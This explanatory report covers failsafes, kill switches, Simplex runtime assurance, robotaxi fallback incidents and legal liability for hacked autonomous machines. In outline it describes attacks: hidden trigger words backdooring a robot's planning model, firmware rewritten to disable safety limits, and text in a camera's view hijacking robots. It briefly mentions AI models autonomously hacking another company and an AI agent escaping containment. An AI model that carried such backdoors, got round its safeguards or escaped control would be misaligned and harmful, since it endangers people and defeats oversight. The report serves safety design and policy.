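# Kill switches, failsafes and liability for hacked autonomous systems

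## What failsafes and kill switches are, and who may answer for a hacked machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out tasks without a person controlling each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, warehouse robots, driverless cars and AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions on a computer, such as issuing refunds or changing code. These systems break down as other machines do. Most also run on software and connect to networks, so an outsider can sometimes take one over. Someone who takes over a car or robot can hurt people from far away.

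Engineers have responded to that danger mainly with devices that stop a machine or keep it harmless, and lawyers with rules on compensation and punishment. People use the terms of both fields loosely. Politicians and journalists call almost any off button a "kill switch". People who call a company "responsible" for a hack might mean that it behaved badly, committed a crime, or only owes somebody money.

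### Devices that stop a machine

A failsafe is a design feature that, when something goes wrong, brings a system to a safe state, in which it can no longer cause the harm in question. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a brake line splits or a carriage comes uncoupled, the pressure drops and the brakes go on, whether or not the driver notices.

Some machines, such as aeroplanes in flight, are not safe when stopped, so engineers rely on spare engines and duplicate computers instead. A failsafe that makes a system safe also does not necessarily make it secure, because anyone who can trigger it can use it for their own ends. For example, an electric door lock that opens when the power fails lets people out of a burning building, but it also lets in a burglar who cuts the power.

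An interlock keeps a machine from running unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, will not heat with its door open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires two independent interlocks that cut off the microwaves as soon as the latch releases or the door opens. According to the FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, a separate monitor must also shut the oven down if one or both interlocks fail. Two interlocks are far less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone, if no single fault can disable both.

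A kill switch lets someone deliberately halt a running system, either on the spot or from a distance. The on-the-spot version is the emergency stop, such as the red button beside an escalator or a factory machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, requires one on most machinery, with exemptions for hand-held tools and machines on which a button would not reduce the risk. The button must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation describes the button as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". This is sensible, because an emergency stop works only if a person sees the danger and reaches the button in time. Engineers often make the button itself failsafe by wiring it so that current flows through it during normal running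 and a broken wire stops the machine.

A machine with a dead man's control runs only while a person holds or presses the control. US law requires the blade of a walk-behind lawn mower to stop within three seconds of the operator letting go of the handle, according to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's summary, *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers*. The control can fail if something other than an attentive person holds it down. In the 2003 Waterfall rail disaster in Australia, the driver had a heart attack at the controls and his slumped body kept the pedal down. Many trains now also sound a warning at intervals and brake if the driver does not respond.

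A remote kill switch acts on a signal sent from elsewhere. The owner of a stolen smartphone can disable it over the network, a feature that California has required since 2015. Such a switch depends on the signal arriving and coming from the right person. The European regulation covers both points for remote-controlled machinery. The machine must respond only to its intended control units, and it must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The automatic stop is in effect a dead man's control that works by radio. For mobile machines that drive themselves, the rules allow a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position.

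In AI, "kill switch" covers a wide range of measures. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes switches at many levels, from the hardware to the network. An operator might disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, or block one internet address or many. The firm with technical control at a given level may not be the one that made the AI, so a shutdown order must name the right system and reach the right firm.

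Stephen Bigelow of TechTarget, a trade publisher, describes a kill switch for AI agents inside a business. It revokes an agent's passwords and access keys and cuts it off from other systems. He advises keeping the switch outside the agent's reasoning, and having the agent enter a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the switch. He also calls the switch an integral part of the agent's software design, which is in tension with keeping it outside the agent's reasoning. People disagree about how separate a shutdown mechanism has to be.

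### How an outsider gets control

A compromised system is one whose behaviour an unauthorised outsider has changed or taken over. There are three main routes.

The most direct is remote takeover. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published a method for gaining full control of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. As Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) recounts, the attacker needed only to be within Bluetooth range, with no password and no pairing. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two separate routes to full control, and could not point to a firmware version verified to fix them. Some takeovers take less skill than that. A survey of humanoid robots, *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025), cites researchers who found more than 100 systems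 running ROS, a widely used robot software platform, open to the public internet. Anyone who found one could send it basic movement commands without logging in. ("SoK", for "systematization of knowledge", is the label that computer-security researchers put on surveys of their field.)

An attacker can also tamper with an update or a supplied part and let the owner install it. *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a doctored software package that stole a robot's security credentials, which an attacker could use to forge control messages that the robot accepted as genuine.

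The part may also be an AI model. *MuTRAP* (2025) presents an attack that hides trigger words in the language model a robot uses to plan its tasks. Without the trigger words, the sabotaged model still completed its tasks at a high rate, so a buyer who tested it would probably see nothing wrong. An attacker can reach the safeguards themselves by the same route. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), which analyses possible attacks on robots that run on language models, includes one in which someone with access during maintenance rewrites the robot's firmware to change its safety limits or disable its protective functions.

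An attacker can mislead a machine with false inputs or instructions without changing its software. In an attack called FusionRipper, researchers used fake GPS signals to shift a vehicle's estimate of its own position without setting off its internal alarms. Robots that interpret camera images with an AI model may also treat words in view as orders. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists a study in which researchers hijacked real robots with a piece of paper. But a false input does not always cause an accident. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how an error has to pass from perception through planning to the controls before it has a physical effect, and finds practical limits on many of these attacks.

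All of these cases are researchers' demonstrations or analyses, and none had a victim. They show that the routes exist, but not how often criminals use them.

### Harm without an intruder

Plenty of harm involves no outsider. In a plain malfunction, a sensor wears out or a programmer makes an error, and the machine does something nobody intended.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes misuse, misalignment and mistakes. In misuse, a user tells the AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, where "knowingly" is broad enough to cover a bias picked up in training as well as deliberate deception. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid burns out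 a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A hacked robot fits none of these definitions neatly, since its user may also be a victim.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* called this an "inadvertent and autonomous hack". No outsider had taken over OpenAI's models, so there was no outside hacker to sue.

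It can be hard to tell these cases apart afterwards. The security company Trend Micro showed that small changes to an industrial robot arm's settings could cause slight, undetected errors in its movement that look like wear from the outside. The European machinery rules therefore require machines to record evidence of interventions in their safety-critical software, legitimate or not. Without such a record, an injured worker and the manufacturer may both be unable to prove whether the machine was hacked.

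### Who might answer, and for what

Suppose an intruder takes over a warehouse robot through an unprotected Bluetooth connection and drives it into a worker. The maker had released a fix, but the warehouse had not installed it.

The attacker is the obvious person to hold responsible, if anyone can find them. The second candidate is the designer, meaning whoever makes the system or its parts, including software suppliers and AI developers. The third is the operator, meaning whoever owns, runs or deploys the system, here the warehouse company. The last is the robot itself. No court today would order a robot to pay damages, but some philosophers and lawyers take the idea seriously, partly because they worry about a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

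Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The worker would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, and that the failure caused her injury. She would argue that a careful maker would not have shipped a robot that strangers could command, or that a careful employer would have installed security fixes. Either company could defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care, even though the robot hit her.

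Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In product law it falls mainly on manufacturers and sellers, and the worker would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. After a hack, she would more likely allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in how the product was conceived, than a defect in the making of one unit. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer, so these cases still involve much of the same argument about care as negligence cases.

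Under either rule the worker must prove causation. She must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's failure. The maker might dispute this if the robot had a second flaw that the intruder could have used just as easily. She must also show that the failure and the injury are connected closely enough for the law to hold the defendant liable. A later crime can sometimes break that connection and relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability. Lawyers then call the crime a superseding cause.

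Whether someone must pay, whether they are guilty of a crime and whether they deserve blame are separate questions. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done, and doesn't require a court, so we might think badly of an engineer who ignored a warning even if, by luck, nobody got hurt. Criminal guilt leads to punishment by the state. It normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for serious offences, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

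The duty to pay moves a loss from the victim to somebody else. It requires a lower standard of proof, and it can fall on a company that did nothing blameworthy or an insurer that had no part in the accident. In the warehouse case, it would be consistent for the attacker to go to prison, the maker to pay the hospital bill, and a manager who had put off the update for months to receive the sharpest moral criticism.

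### The two disputes

One dispute is over how dangerous machines should shut down. Some engineers and safety researchers want a shutdown mechanism independent of the system it guards, so that no single fault or intrusion can disable both. Others put more weight on a controlled fallback, such as a driverless car's minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state the car tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Critics of remotely operated switches consider the switches themselves dangerous. Another question is whether an AI system can be relied on to allow itself to be shut down.

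People also disagree about who should control the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Law360 reported that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

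The other dispute is about who should answer for a hacked machine. Some argue that only the attacker should, because nobody else meant any harm. Others would hold the designer liable whenever the hack was foreseeable, or the operator, who chose to run the machine and was in charge of it. A smaller group argues that a sufficiently advanced system could itself bear responsibility. Many lawyers would divide the loss among several of these parties, which leaves open how large each share should be and who pays when one attack disables thousands of machines.

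## The case for a shutdown mechanism independent of the system it guards

Safety engineers have long held that anything capable of causing a catastrophe needs a separate means of stopping it, simple enough for people to understand completely. If the shutdown runs on the same computer as everything else, one fault can both create the danger and disable the shutdown. Nobody can list in advance all the ways a complicated machine will go wrong, but a separate device only has to respond to the dangerous condition, such as too much pressure in a tank, whatever the cause.

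### Brakes, reactors and rockets

George Westinghouse's first railway air brake, of 1869, stopped a train by sending compressed air down a pipe from the locomotive. If the pipe burst, the driver had no brakes. In his failsafe design of 1872, a loss of pressure puts the brakes on. Each carriage carries its own tank of compressed air, and pressure in the pipe keeps a valve from releasing that air into the brakes. One limit is that the tanks leak slowly, so a parked train still needs handbrakes.

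US nuclear safety rules apply the same principle to reactors. A control system runs the reactor from day to day, and a protection system shuts it down when measurements leave the safe range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says official concern about common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards, dates to at least 1969. Its predecessor issued general design criteria in 1971.

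Three criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* bear directly on independence. Criterion 22 covers redundant channels, which are duplicate chains of equipment that can each do the job. Natural disasters, maintenance and accidents must not disable all of them, and designers must use different kinds of parts and operating principles as far as is practical. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power, is disconnected or catches fire. Criterion 24 requires protection to be separate from control. The two may share parts, but if a shared part fails, the remaining system must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence.

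The text in force in August 2026 still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of duplicate equipment among the matters the criteria have not yet settled.

Rockets carry a flight termination system that ends the flight if the rocket veers towards a populated area, for example by cutting the engines or blowing the vehicle apart. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US military test ranges and NASA share, requires this system to work independently of every other system on the vehicle. No single failure may disable it, each duplicate half must have its own power source, and its predicted reliability must be at least 0.999. The launch range's own safety staff operate the controls, so the operators are independent too.

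Some of the rules cover pilotless aircraft with an autopilot, which are closer to the machines in this dispute. Where such an aircraft has a separate termination system, that system takes priority over the ordinary command link, which must not be able to override it. Because a false alarm destroys the vehicle, the Range Commanders Council also requires analysis of single faults that could set the system off by mistake.

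### The Therac-25

The best-known evidence for the engineers' view comes from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated its accidents. The fullest account is therefore *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which the academics Leveson and Turner pieced together from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the machine made X-rays by firing the beam at a target, and a filter then absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

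The Therac-20, an earlier model, was based on a machine that hospitals had used without a computer. It had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep it from running in an unsafe state, and its software merely added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from earlier machines. AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

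Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. The first was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia. She told the technician "You burned me," and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with around 200 rads in a typical single treatment. She lost a breast and the use of her arm.

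Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five times during one treatment while its display read "no dose". The operator restarted it after each of the first four stops, as was normal because the machines stopped so often. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed to have made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". The clinic's consultant and then Canada's radiation regulator asked for a device, separate from the computer, to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, suffered a burn, and AECL told her hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused it.

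In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed that everything matched. The machine then stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and she pressed the key to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor unplugged, so she did not know that her patient was hurt and trying to get off the table. He died five months later. In April she made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks.

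The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the error at will. It depended on how quickly she made a correction. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming mistake it checked for changes only at the start of that period. If she made a correction later in the period, the turntable moved into position for electrons while the beam stayed set for X-rays.

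The last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987, came from a different error. The software checked the turntable only if a counter was not zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that instant, the machine fired a full-power beam with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient probably received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April.

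Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that a Therac-20, an older model than the Therac-25, blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students used it for training. He traced the trouble to their erratic typing, which triggered the same bug that had killed the Therac-25 patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the bug was only a nuisance because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines provide something close to a controlled comparison, although they differed in other ways and the comparison covers only one of the Therac-25's bugs.

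In February 1987 the US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not assure safety. AECL's final plan added a circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does, as well as a separate turntable sensor and more interlocks. *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25* (Huff, 2003) reports that the eleven machines went back into service and nobody reported another accident. AECL corrected the software and manuals at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the later record how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

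Leveson and Turner also warn against naming a single cause. Besides the missing interlocks, they blame poor software practice, unrealistic risk estimates and a company that did not follow up reports of injuries. A proper investigation of the first burn might have spared the later patients without any new hardware. They accept that software can include some protection against its own errors, but conclude that safety should never depend on software alone, because "there will always be another bug". Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them.

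### What a second channel is worth

Engineers can estimate how much a separate safeguard adds. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a shutdown system that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the grade depends partly on the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system does not work when needed. SIL 1 requires a probability below one in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires less than one in 10,000.

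Take a single channel, made up of a sensor, some logic and a valve that can stop the process. Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that staff test the channel every T hours and repair whatever they find. The probability that it has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. This rises steadily from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is:

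λT/2

Now add a second, identical channel, and let either one stop the process. The protection fails only if both channels have failed. If their faults are independent, the probability of that at time t is (λt)². Averaging over the test interval means integrating (λt)² from 0 to T and dividing by T, which gives:

(λT)²/3

Squaring the result for one channel gives (λT)²/4, which is too low. Staff test both channels at the same time, so both are most likely to be broken shortly before the next test. *Reliability* (2023), from the 61508 Association, an industry body that gives guidance on the standard, corrects for this.

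Real channels are rarely independent. They might share a power supply, come from one bad batch or have the same careless technician. The usual model assumes that a fraction β of all faults disable both channels at once. The other faults remain independent, with a rate of (1−β)λ, while the shared ones behave like faults in a single channel with a rate of βλ. The average probability of failure on demand is then about:

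((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

Suppose λ is 0.000001 per hour, or one fault per million hours, and staff test once a year, so T is 8,760 hours.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in | Meets the figure for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | 230 demands | SIL 2 |
| Two independent channels | 0.000026 | 39,000 demands | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, β = 10% | 0.00046 | 2,200 demands | SIL 3 |

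In theory, an independent second channel makes the system about 170 times more reliable. If a tenth of faults are shared, the improvement falls to less than tenfold, and shared faults account for about 95% of the remaining risk. A third identical channel would lower the probability of failure only from 0.00046 to 0.00044, while cutting the proportion of shared faults (β) to 1% would lower it to 0.00007 with just two channels. A designer with money to spend should therefore usually make the two channels less alike before buying a third.

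Each extra channel can also stop the process for no reason, so plants often install three and require two to agree before shutting down. With β at 10%, that arrangement has a failure probability of about 0.0005, hardly worse than the pair, and one faulty sensor cannot halt production by itself.

How people run the plant can matter more than any of this. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same fault rate and test interval for two independent channels. They then suppose that staff switch off both channels for a month whenever one needs repair, while the plant keeps running. The repairs alone add about 0.0015 to the probability of failure on demand, more than 50 times the original figure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include repair time and faults the equipment detects itself.

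### What an attacker changes

These formulas treat faults as random. The 61508 Association says the accepted model assumes random hardware failures at constant rates, and cautions that real rates can easily be three times higher or lower. Software bugs already fit this model badly. The Tyler bug did not develop with wear, and anyone who typed in a certain way could trigger it. IEC 61508 deals with design errors mainly through rules on how engineers specify, write and check a system, which the formulas do not include.

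The model fits intruders even less well. Two independent channels are very reliable on paper because it would take two unrelated accidents to defeat them. But an intruder will look for whatever the channels have in common, such as a network connection, a maintenance laptop, a password or the same firmware, and can use it to make both fail together, even if accidental faults have almost never affected both. The β in an engineer's calculation comes from experience of accidents, so it is a poor guide to this risk.

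An attacker can also disable the safeguard first and then create the emergency, whereas the calculation assumes that emergencies arise whether or not the safeguard is working. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency in 100 came from someone who had already disabled both channels. The overall chance of failure would then be just over 0.01, more than 20 times the figure in the table, and a system that seemed to reach SIL 3 would perform like SIL 1. Nobody has reliable figures for how often this happens, but in the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

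None of this defeats the argument for independence, but it makes the standard of independence harder to meet. Two computers in separate cabinets may be independent enough to protect against overheating but not against someone who has the password to both. A fuse, a spring-loaded relief valve or a circuit like the one AECL eventually fitted has no password and runs no code that a remote intruder could change. Someone standing next to such a device can still bypass it, and a device that relies on a networked sensor is only as trustworthy as the sensor's readings. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 tells designers to analyse security threats when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but mostly leaves the methods to other standards.

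The engineers' approach carries over only partly to AI. Feldgoise and colleagues give safety instrumented systems, the separate sensors, logic and valves that shut down refineries and chemical plants, as an established example of what an AI kill switch might do. A refinery's shutdown system can act on a pressure reading, but no comparable reading shows that an AI agent has become dangerous, and the agent may be running on several companies' machines. If an agent escaped from a closed environment without its operator noticing, Feldgoise and colleagues think stopping it might take a combination of broad switches and more coordination. Cutting the power to a chip is still independent of the software, but someone has to know which chip the agent is using.

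### What current machinery rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, treats sabotage as a safety problem. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazard. A hardware or logic fault must not create a hazardous situation. For machines that learn, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard.

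The international standard ISO 13850 (2015) covers emergency stops. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing. The machine may either cut power to its motors at once or use that power to brake first and then cut it. A second international standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. New editions of both parts, published in February 2025, specify the required reliability of safety functions in more detail and add cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. Both standards are voluntary, so they have no legal start date of their own, but manufacturers often follow them as a convenient way to show that a machine meets the law.

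These rules require less separation than those for reactors and rockets. A robot's maker may run safety functions as software on a programmable controller if it can show they are reliable enough. The emergency stop button often has its own wiring, but the speed limits and protective zones that keep a robot from hitting anyone are commonly software. An intruder who rewrites the firmware might remove them and leave the worker with only the button. The button also helps only if stopping is safe, which is usually true for a robot arm but not for a car in fast traffic. Engineers have developed the minimal risk condition for that case.

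## The case for a controlled fallback instead of an immediate stop

Aircraft and ventilators, like cars, are dangerous to stop. An aircraft that loses its engines and flight controls falls, and a patient whose ventilator switches off may stop breathing. Engineers who build such machines argue that a safeguard should bring them to a safe state in a controlled way, even if that takes longer and needs more equipment.

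Stopping the chain reaction is only part of making a nuclear reactor safe, even though reactors are the usual model for a plain shutdown. The control rods stop the reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first around 6% of full power, and pumps must carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, cooling failed, and three cores melted.

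Software that people rely on has the same problem. If a hospital uses an AI program to assign beds, switching it off also stops bed assignments, unless staff still know how to make them themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

### Working through a fault

A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state. Engineers usually do this by duplicating components. If an aircraft has two flight computers and they disagree, the crew cannot tell which one to trust. With three, the two that agree can outvote the third. Some systems can keep working on limited power. A twin-engined airliner can reach an airport on one engine, and many ventilators switch to a battery when the mains fails.

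Duplication does not help if the copies share a flaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew in 1996, carried two identical guidance units, and engineers had designed each to shut down after a software error. That was a reasonable response if only one unit failed, because the other could take over. But both units hit the same error less than a tenth of a second apart and shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

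For driverless cars, the goal of the fallback is the minimal risk condition. The term comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose J3016 standard sorts automated driving into levels from 0 to 5. A level 3 car may ask a person to take over when it cannot continue. A level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

The standard does not set a minimum for how safe that condition has to be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for such a minimum for four years. He writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane while waiting for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

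### When the backup should take over

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, while limiting the harm it can do. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller does the everyday driving or flying, a much simpler baseline controller can only keep the system safe, and a monitor switches control between them. ASTM F3269, an aircraft standard first published in 2017, sets out how to apply the approach to complex flight software.

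The monitor must act before the system breaks a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car moving at speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

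The monitor therefore repeats a short cycle:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out what state the system could be in by the next check.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through.
4. If it is not, the baseline controller takes over.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter jets from crashing into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

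For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the baseline controller might simply brake. Suppose the car travels at speed v, the brakes take τ seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a constant rate a. The car covers vτ before the brakes respond. It then takes v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/2a. The distance it needs is:

vτ + v²/2a

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the advanced controller might be accelerating at 3 m/s², it should switch at about 53 metres.

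Stopping distance rises quickly on slippery roads and at higher speeds. On a slippery road that allows only 2.5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second on a dry road, it needs 105 metres. By the same rule, a car whose sensors reliably detect obstacles only 80 metres ahead should not exceed about 26 metres per second, even on a dry road.

Braking in time for an obstacle ahead does not protect the car from a lorry close behind. To pull over, the car must also find a gap in the next lane and a clear place to stop, so the backup controller needs much more information and is harder to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid this verification problem by checking the backup controller's output while the system runs, instead of proving in advance that the controller is always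 safe. They proved that the design is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft, where the checks prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

### What robotaxis did when they fell back

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. As it did so, it dragged the woman, who was underneath, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

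An immediate stop would clearly have been better for her, though a car may still need to move after some collisions, such as one that leaves it on a railway crossing. The case shows that a fallback involving movement depends on the car's sensors and software, which may have just failed.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up and some cars waited at the intersections.

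In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

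*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars off the streets, and reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

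Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. A small shortage of staff can cause a queue like Waymo's. If workers can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, 275 cars are waiting after 55 minutes. Smith adds that some of the stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered them may have mattered too. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often.

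Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

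Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system and should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that the cause was a "safe stop" function whose designers had not allowed for many cars stopping at once. These are informed guesses, since the police said only that the system had failed. China then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

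The incidents in Wuhan and San Francisco are evidence against stopping in the lane as a general rule. Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but a problem with a shared network or queue can stop a whole fleet at once. The incidents also show that a fallback should not depend on outside help when that help is least available. It is harder to judge how often cars pull over without trouble, because the news does not cover those cases.

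Operators can also reduce service before the cars get into difficulty. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that when a storm approached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. The company acted more quickly than it had in the blackout, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide the same month, after incidents in construction zones, but kept its cars working on city streets.

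### Graduated responses for AI services

The operator of an AI service can also withdraw it in stages. Suppose an online shop's AI agent has started issuing refunds to fraudsters. Staff could throttle it (limit how fast it acts). If it normally issues 600 refunds an hour and staff need ten minutes to confirm the problem, throttling it to a tenth of its speed would cut the refunds issued in that time from 100 to ten. They could instead remove its payment tool but let it keep answering customers' questions, or hand the work to an older model, a fixed set of rules or human clerks. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to throttle or suspend a system as well as shut it down.

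The levels of intervention that Feldgoise and colleagues describe, from the hardware to the network, offer a similar choice. Against a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, a company might:

- block the internet addresses that the criminal uses
- restrict access to the interface through which customers' programs reach the model
- block the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools
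- disconnect the chips on which the model runs

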